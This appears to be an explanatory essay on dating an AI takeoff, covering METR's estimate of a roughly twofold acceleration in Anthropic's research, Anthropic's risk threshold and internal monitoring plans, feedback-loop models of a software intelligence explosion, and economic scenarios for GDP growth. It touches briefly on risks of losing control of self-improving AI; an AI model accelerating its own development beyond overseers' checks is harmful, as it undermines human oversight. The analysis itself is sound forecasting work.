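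If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate would be 1.2 without AI. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is a smaller effect than "80% of the increase" sounds.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration within twelve months, such as a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas. It found nothing significant, but it is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

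Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a reasonable concern, but it means that the best evidence about the feedback loop is the least likely to be made public.

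### Other readings of the same scores

Toby Ord offers the strongest alternative that Rodriguez has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord thinks the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 with other methods. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs.

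There are two reasons to doubt a figure as low as 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the scores are only the part of the evidence METR was allowed to publish, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Tadepalli also checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in real use.

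The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he mentions several other ways to interpret METR's finding and says that he does not take the gains at face value:

- It is a one-time jump.
- The benchmarks are saturating.
- Developers are aiming at the tests, so scores rise more than real ability does.
- Anthropic has moved more of its training compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results.
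- Returns to money and hardware are actually diminishing.

Some of these readings are more damaging than others. Saturation usually flattens scores rather than making them rise faster. METR's finding about compute only partly answers the point about reinforcement learning, because a company can shift more of its compute to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute, but the public cannot check the result. Such a shift is also limited because reinforcement learning's share of compute cannot exceed 100%.

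The one-time jump is the hardest to rule out with a single year of data. Suppose an index has been gaining 10 points a year and stands at 100 when something changes. The table shows three possible futures.

| Months after the change | One-time jump of 10, then the old pace | Steady pace, twice as fast | Pace that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 115 | 110 | 108 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 18 | 125 | 130 | 138 |
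| 24 | 130 | 140 | 165 |

If an index makes two years of progress in one, it may have jumped to a higher level with no lasting change in its rate of progress. The rate may instead have risen and then levelled off, or it may still be rising, as it would with a strengthening feedback loop. Readings at six months help to distinguish these cases, but scores are noisy, and new models arrive only every few months.

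The pace of progress can also change for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented this training technique without help from AI.

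### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this metric at a sustained twofold acceleration, meaning AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"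 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in a document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible, because the first concerns one model and the second rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. An analyst who dates the takeoff from the announcement to investors would therefore be using a forecast, because no model has yet been judged to meet the threshold.

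Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. If it means that the company's progress has doubled for any reason, METR's central estimate is exactly at the threshold. If it counts only the part due to AI, the same estimate gives about 1.7, which is too low. At the top of METR's range, where progress has tripled, the part due to AI would be about 2.1. Cotra, who now works at METR, reads the evidence and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to tell in which month the acceleration passed 2.

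On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work. A government that wanted to use this metric as a trigger would need its own access to the data.

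### When a speed-up can sustain itself

Even a real and lasting doubling of the pace would not necessarily lead to a software intelligence explosion. Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing while METR measured its pace, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to sustain itself without extra chips or people. Whether it can depends on how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

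Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than 1:

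direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making algorithms 1% better has a direct effect of speeding up discovery by 0.6%. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by another 0.6%. The total effect is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Because this is less than 1, discovery speeds up by proportionally less than the algorithms improve, so growth slows down. If a 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by 1% instead of 0.6%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. In most industries the direct effect is well below 1, because the easiest ideas are found first.

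Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare this condition with data. They calculate that the condition holds only if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a 15-point rise in one year would make research about 3.6 times as productive at 9% per point, and about 8 times as productive at 15%.

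On this estimate, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But the return has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the acceleration will become self-sustaining in the near future. The 9% also depends on reported speed-ups of the kind METR distrusts. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the feedback loop is weaker than estimated.

The loop could also strengthen without much effect outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise AI systems, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Hanson notes that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding, plausibly because the answers are easy to verify. He does not expect an AI that excels at them to learn most other jobs much faster.

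### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli splits the loop differently. In his model, people and AI divide the tasks that make up AI research. "Capability" is narrower here than elsewhere and means only the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, because he treats a better result as interchangeable with one that takes less compute.

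A software intelligence explosion requires AI to improve quickly in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the work that only people can do limits overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same number of chips has to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Improving efficiency as well has the same effect as adding more automated researchers.

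For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return, and both returns have to be above 1. The efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. He estimates it from two growth rates, both continuously compounded:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep up the pace.

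Nobody has a list of all research tasks that records which ones AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizons to measure capability. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do, so three doublings would leave about 6% of the initial amount. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, which doesn't count toward a software explosion by definition. On these figures, the human-only share shrinks at a rate of 1.16 a year.

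The capability return divides that rate by the growth of research staff, and also by how fast the ceiling on research has to rise. That second number, 0.39, reflects how poorly extra progress on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another:

capability return = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

With unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45. Since every input is uncertain, he also drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values.

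| | Best estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the best estimate mainly because most simulations assume that research tasks substitute for one another less easily than the best estimate assumes. In 37% of simulations only capability improves fast enough, in 7% only efficiency does, and in the remaining 7% neither does.

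Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and most of that evidence is about past AI development. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its return is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

The growth rate of efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the growth rate differ enough on their own to change whether an explosion is predicted. The decline in the price of running openly available models implies growth of 1.17, which gives a return of about 1.4.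 The lowest estimate, 0.09, counts only improvements that work at any scale of training and gives a return of about 0.1.

The model leaves out the compute that researchers need to run experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and this makes an explosion look more likely. Two other simplifications make it look less likely. The model gives no special role to an AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, and it assumes that AI never takes over research completely, although some experts expect something close to that within a few years.

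His data also come mostly from before the acceleration that METR measured. He measures research input by the number of staff, on the grounds that AI did only a small share of the work in that period. Repeating the calculation with figures for late 2026 would require counting AI's work as research input too. That would raise the growth of research input, which is the denominator of both returns, so both would fall unless growth in efficiency and capability had sped up by at least as much.

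Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli finds it close to the threshold. The twofold speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with either finding, because AI could double the pace of research once and then run into diminishing returns, or it could be at an early stage of a longer acceleration. Tadepalli thinks better data on efficiency would do most to settle the question. METR saw Anthropic's historical figures on how efficiently its models run, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of those data.

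## Why economic output lags capability, and when it can lead

Anthropic may have doubled the pace of its AI research in 2026, yet the IMF expects the US economy to grow by only 2.3% this year. Both can be true because AI adds to output only when people use it to make things that others buy. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it."

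Slow adoption and other obstacles can delay the rise in GDP after an AI becomes able to do a job. Output can also rise first, because building a data centre adds to GDP before the AI it runs makes anyone more productive.

### Adoption and reorganisation

Factories took decades to benefit from electricity. The economic historian Paul David found in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Their share passed half around 1920, and factory productivity grew rapidly in the decade that followed. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Steam took even longer. Nicholas Crafts estimated that it contributed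 most to British productivity growth after 1850, more than 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

Productivity growth also lagged the spread of computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects a lag of five to eight years for AI, compared with fifteen for computers. He is an executive at an AI company, so he has an interest in the answer.

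Measured productivity can even fall at first. When a firm pays staff to redesign its work around AI, statisticians count the staff's hours as a cost but mostly don't count the new way of working as output. Productivity then recovers as the firm benefits from the change, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, separate what AI can do from how much people use it. Their model of the US economy gives this approximation:

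rise in productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain on each

In the paper's most extreme scenario for 2030, AI affects 50% of tasks, people use it 60% of the time on those tasks, and it makes the work about 2.2 times as productive, a gain of 0.8 in natural logarithms. Labour's share is 60%, so productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by about 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14%.

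Korinek and colleagues put AI use at only 10% in mid-2026. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but use stayed at 10%, productivity would rise by 2.4%, one sixth of the gain in that scenario with wider use.

### Work that AI cannot yet do

Even if every firm adopted AI at once, the work still done by people could limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such work a weak link. In their model, every task in production is essential, so an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

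How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Output *Y* raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks, and each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of spending. When σ is below 1, the power is negative. If AI does a group of tasks with unlimited productivity, that group's term therefore shrinks to zero. If the group took a share *s* of spending, 1 − *s* of the sum remains, and:

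new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes.

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all work, by pay) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, based partly on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. At that value, AI that was infinitely productive at half of all human work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

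The formula keeps everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the other half of the work. If instead everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining human tasks and does them equally well, those tasks have twice as many workers, and the same method gives a gain of about 48%. If people retrain slowly, the economy will be closer to the smaller figure for some years.

The value of σ matters a great deal, especially when AI can do nearly everything. The history of computing is some evidence for a low value. Chips now have 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but computing equipment's share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have grown. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

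Some economists think that AI will affect much less of the economy. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Daron Acemoglu puts the limit at about 5% of output, because AI learns poorly on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as hiring and teaching. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, unlimited productivity on 5% of output would raise GDP by 2% to 5%. If the barrier is technical, Acemoglu's figure is hard to reconcile with recent progress, but it could still describe how much work firms are willing to delegate to AI.

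Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% in 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

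The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, nearly twice what the IMF expects for the United States in 2026, so its dates look early. The slower one leaves out the possibility that AI breaks with the historical pattern. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones will consider.

Under this formula, annual growth depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. If AI took over 95% of the economy within ten years, output would grow 3.6-fold even with σ at 0.3, or about 14% a year. Weak links therefore rule out double-digit growth only while AI leaves a large part of the economy untouched.

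### Equipment, regulation and AI that stays private

An AI that takes over a task needs chips, power and buildings to do it. Korinek and colleagues represent this with the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage rise in the capital stock when capital's rental price rises by 1%. In their extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21% above its path without AI if the elasticity is 1, 32% above if it is 3, and 43% above if investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return. Scarce capital can therefore cut the gain by about half, even if the AI is equally capable and firms are equally eager to use it.

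The effect of regulation is harder to quantify because nobody knows which rules governments will keep, but the weak-link formula gives a rough ceiling. If rules kept AI out of a fifth of the economy and AI made output unlimited in the rest, total output would only double at σ = 0.3, unless workers moved into the protected part. Health care alone is nearly a fifth of US GDP. But regulators would face growing pressure to relax the rules as everything else became cheaper.

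The most capable AI may also stay inside the company that built it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied partly on models that outsiders could not use, so customers produced nothing with them. The company's own use of such models may add little to measured output. Statisticians count in-house software and research as investment, but they value it at what it cost to make because nobody buys it. If AI makes a discovery for $1 million that would once have cost $100 million, the discovery directly adds $1 million to GDP. The rest of its value appears in output only when the discovery reaches products.

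### What the figures show so far

In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the unweighted share had risen to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI around 2031, although adoption of a new technology often speeds up after a slow start.

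The survey counts a firm as an adopter whether it uses AI for one task or most, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that people use AI for only 10% of the work it affects. They estimate that it affects 14% of all tasks, based on which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for. Those data cover only one company's product and date from late 2025, so the 14% estimate is probably too low.

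Output can lag capability even after people adopt AI, as software development shows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. For a 180% rise in coding, the weak-link model gives about a 30% rise in releases if coding is half the cost of a release and σ is 0.3. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users. AI may learn to do those tasks too, so the results don't show how long the gap will last. The number of releases also doesn't measure their quality.

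As Messer says, productivity statistics for the whole economy show little effect, but the estimates for mid-2026 imply that the effect should be small. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 by a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 gives a rise in productivity of 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024, or three to five months of ordinary growth. Revisions to the official figures could easily hide a rise of that size.

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues have nearly the same GDP until 2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027, so ordinary growth in late 2026 is poor evidence against a large effect by 2030. Growth of 2.3% is slightly above the 2% they assume for an economy without AI, but it doesn't show that AI has helped, because data centre construction and other causes could easily account for the difference.

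### Two models that link capability to output

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the feedback loop between AI investment and output, links capability to output through effective compute. In the model, using more effective compute for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while using more to run trained models adds "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do. AI, human labour and other capital together then produce output.

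In *GATE*, output can trail capability because there isn't enough compute to run AI on every task it can do, or because the tasks it cannot do limit total output. Building quickly also costs more than building slowly. An optional setting adds uncertainty about how much work extra compute will automate, which can make investors more cautious. Users choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce permanently.

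In *GATE*, a single planner makes all the choices to maximise people's consumption over time. That leaves little room for a hospital that ignores useful software or a government that bans it. *GATE* also doesn't distinguish mental tasks from manual ones, so it cannot show offices automating years before building sites. It is better suited to estimating how much AI investment an economy would support than how long firms would take to use the resulting AI.

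Korinek and colleagues take the opposite approach. They start with assumptions about AI capability and use, then calculate GDP, wages and unemployment with a model.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
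| New human tasks for every four that AI automates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI does, which is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. Output rises by more than productivity because automation moves work from people to machines, which encourages investors to build more machines. The extreme scenario has 56% more capital than an economy without AI.

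Faster research contributes almost nothing. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The economists say this estimate is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They also say the productivity gain they assume for each task in effect already includes the benefits of AI improving itself.

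The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and the economists assign no probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. In October, according to Financial Express, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting in Bangkok that $44 trillion sounded far-fetched but followed from AI continuing to improve. The $44 trillion figure also requires firms to use AI for 60% of the work it affects, up from 10% three and a half years earlier.

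A survey for the study suggests that the public already expects use to lag capability. The median answers from nearly 11,000 US adults were that by 2030 AI would do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional, but that people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Running the answers through the model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

### Whether growth could pass 10% by 2040

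Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that even an explosion in AI capabilities is extremely unlikely to push growth in advanced economies above 10% within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, because machines that replace workers stop labour from limiting output. But they think it would require all of these conditions:

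- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, rather than on ones that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The spending condition depends on what people want as well as what machines can do. In an earlier essay, *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that, as in the Baumol effect, a growing share of spending will go to a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of what makes it valuable.

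The worry about buyers goes back at least to the writer Martin Ford. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, another post on Imas's blog, quotes him as saying that workers and consumers are mostly the same people. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is about what it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. The owners of capital would therefore have to buy or invest most of the extra output. They might well do so by building more data centres and factories, but the model simply assumes that demand keeps up.

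Moll and Imas are less convincing when they say that every condition must hold. The extreme scenario reaches growth of 15.4% with hardly any contribution from faster research, although it assumes large gains from AI. Cyberattacks would have to stop firms from producing to lower GDP much, because GDP doesn't subtract the value of destroyed property and repairs add to it.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about future income levels rather than growth rates. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise over the same period takes 16.6%. This is a useful check on claims of sustained growth, but less useful for judging a single fast year. If growth were 2.5% a year for ten years and then 5%, 8% and 12% in the next three, income would be only 63% higher after 13 years, even though growth had passed 10%.

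They have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A year of 12% growth in that period would contradict their essay but wouldn't lose them the bet, so the bet is a weaker commitment than the essay.

The main challenge to their view is that robots might eventually do any physical job. If AI can do only mental work, physical work will still limit output. With fully general robots, production would not need people, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for output to grow indefinitely, from supplementary work, which the economy could do without. He argues that machines will eventually take over all the bottleneck work, and that economic growth will then depend on growth in computing power.

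How fast a fully automated economy grows still depends on how much its machines produce. If machines do all the work, then:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

If the economy invests 20% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, each dollar of machines must produce $0.75 a year for 10% growth and $1.75 for 30%. The US economy now produces about $0.29 a year for each dollar of capital, including what workers contribute. If the economy invested half its output, $0.70 would be enough for 30% growth. General robots would remove the limit on growth, but growth would be fast only if the robots were also cheap and productive.

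Charles Jones, who co-wrote both the weak-link paper and the Anthropic scenarios, also sees explosive growth as possible in principle. *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, published by the think tank AEI, quotes him as saying that if machines did all the work of making goods and finding ideas, there would be increasing returns, meaning that doubling the machines would more than double output. AEI replies that a model becomes less reliable the further it moves from the conditions it was built to explain.

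That is a good reason to doubt any particular date for an explosion, and an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions that growth will stay below 10%. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years, so they could accept the argument about robots and still expect the robots to arrive too late to affect growth in that period. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, and largely for this reason don't extend it beyond 2030.

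### When spending comes before productivity

GDP counts the construction of a data centre when it happens, even if nobody ever uses the AI inside it. Messer says the largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres, chips and power capacity in 2025, and that US growth would look weaker without this spending. But his comparison doesn't subtract imports.

Investment adds to GDP, but GDP measures only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a US company buys a server for $100,000 and $70,000 of that goes to foreign suppliers, US GDP rises by $30,000. What matters for growth is also the increase in spending since the year before, not its level:

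contribution to growth = (1 − imported share) × increase in spending / GDP

If spending by the largest cloud companies rose 70% to $300 billion in 2025, the increase was about $124 billion, or 0.4% of US GDP.

| Imported share of the extra spending | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 percentage points |
| Half | 0.2 |
| Three quarters | 0.1 |

Broader counts, which include other companies and software, give larger gross figures, and estimates that subtract imports differ. Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners put the net contribution at 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points over the first three quarters of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025, because much of the money went to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea. The net figure depends on which imports an analyst attributes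 to AI, and trade statistics don't record whether an imported chip is going to a data centre.

Imports don't need to be subtracted from world output, because one country's imports are another's exports. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach 1% of gross world product in 2026. If that spending is growing by 70% a year, the increase adds about 0.4 percentage points to world growth, out of the 3.1% that the IMF forecasts. The true figure is lower if some of the money would otherwise have gone into other investments.

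The construction boom makes rising output a less reliable sign that AI is changing the economy. Korinek and colleagues leave the boom out of their scenarios, and in the modest one AI adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2030. Someone comparing actual growth with their figures could therefore mistake construction for a productivity gain of the same size. To avoid this, an analyst can subtract AI-related investment, net of imports, from output and check whether the rest is growing faster than before.

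The boost from construction also fades unless spending keeps rising. If AI investment levelled off at $1 trillion a year, it would stop adding to growth, even though companies would be installing more chips than ever. If investment then fell by half, world growth would drop by about 0.4 percentage points that year, possibly just as firms were learning to use the AI they already had.

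## Dating the same scenarios by each metric

Three hypothetical scenarios illustrate how much the date of a takeoff can depend on the metric. Two of them, "substantial" and "extreme", come from Korinek and colleagues and cover the US economy up to the start of 2030. The third, the fast-capability path, follows Moll and Imas in combining an explosion in AI capabilities with economic growth of only 4–5% a year.

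Moll and Imas don't give dates for AI's abilities, so the fast-capability path uses dates from the AI Futures Project. In that path, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, which was Kokotajlo's median forecast in April. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) follows 18 months later, which is the group's full-speed estimate according to Gan.

### Seven criteria on three paths

Korinek and colleagues don't date either milestone, but they do specify the share of tasks that AI affects, which rises along an S-shaped curve towards all cognitive work, or about 62% of all work. As a stand-in, the table dates the Automated Coder to when AI affects half of cognitive work, and TED-AI to when it affects 95%, extending the curve past 2030 where necessary. AI is further along in coding than in most other cognitive work, so an Automated Coder could arrive earlier than the table shows. But AI can affect a task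 long before it can do the task better than an expert, so the TED-AI dates are probably too early.

Korinek and colleagues show yearly growth only in a chart, so the date for 10% growth is an estimate from their equations and their published figures for 2030.

| Criterion | Substantial | Extreme | Fast capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip growth accelerates (three doublings in a row, each at least a quarter shorter) | Unclear | Probably, but undated | Never |
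| AI research at a leading developer goes twice as fast | 2026 or 2027 | 2026 or 2027 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Automated Coder | Spring 2030 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| TED-AI | 2039 | 2032 | End of 2029 |
| US output grows 10% in twelve months | Not by 2030 | Late 2028 | Never |
| US output doubles in four years | Not by 2030 | Not by 2030 | Never |
| US output doubles in one year | Not by 2030 | Not by 2030 | Never |

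The research criterion gives the same date on every path because all three start in late 2026, when METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about twofold. "Never" in the last column means not while growth stays at 4–5%, a rate at which output takes 14 to 18 years to double.

In the extreme scenario, growth passes 10% about three years before TED-AI. On the fast-capability path, TED-AI arrives in 2029 and growth never gets near 10%. So neither metric reliably comes first, even among scenarios with rapid AI progress.

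A forecaster who had only GDP figures could also easily confuse two very different scenarios. In the substantial scenario, US growth is 5.4% in the year to January 2030, only slightly above the top of the range for the fast-capability path. But in the substantial scenario AI can help with about half of office work in 2030, while on the fast-capability path it is already better than the best experts at nearly everything. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

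### Why 15% growth does not pass the four-year test

Growth of 15% a year doubles output in about five years. Korinek and colleagues measure growth as a change in logarithms, so their figure of 15.4% is 16.6% as an ordinary annual percentage, which doubles output in 4.5 years. An economy growing steadily at this rate would never double in four years, because that takes growth of about 19% a year.

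In the extreme scenario, output grows by only about 43% between January 2026 and January 2030, because most of the acceleration comes at the end. If growth then kept rising by five percentage points a year, the first four-year doubling would finish around the start of 2032, more than three years after growth passed 10%. The scenario would therefore count as explosive by one common threshold but not yet as a takeoff by Christiano's criterion. Korinek and colleagues say its consequences are much larger and faster than those of any event in history.

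The criterion also concerns world output, but the scenario covers only the United States. If the rest of the world grew by 3% in 2029, world growth would be about 7% at market exchange rates, or about 5% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. On either measure, world growth would not reach 10% before 2030.

### What counts as a year

The date when growth reaches 10% depends on how one calculates annual growth. The table compares output at the end of each twelve months with output at the start. Official annual figures compare average output in one calendar year with the average in the year before, so an acceleration shows up in them later.

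| Measure of growth, extreme scenario | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the year to the end | about 11% | 16.6% |
| Average for the year against the previous year's average | about 8% | about 14% |

Measured by annual averages, growth first passes 10% in 2029, and the government would first publish that figure in early 2030. This is more than a year later than the date in the table of criteria, although the economy is the same.

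How annual growth is measured could also decide Moll and Imas's bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. In the extreme scenario, output per person grows by about 16% from the start of 2029 to the end, so they would lose. If growth is measured using annual averages, it is a little under 14%, and they would still be winning.

### What the scenarios imply for chips and research

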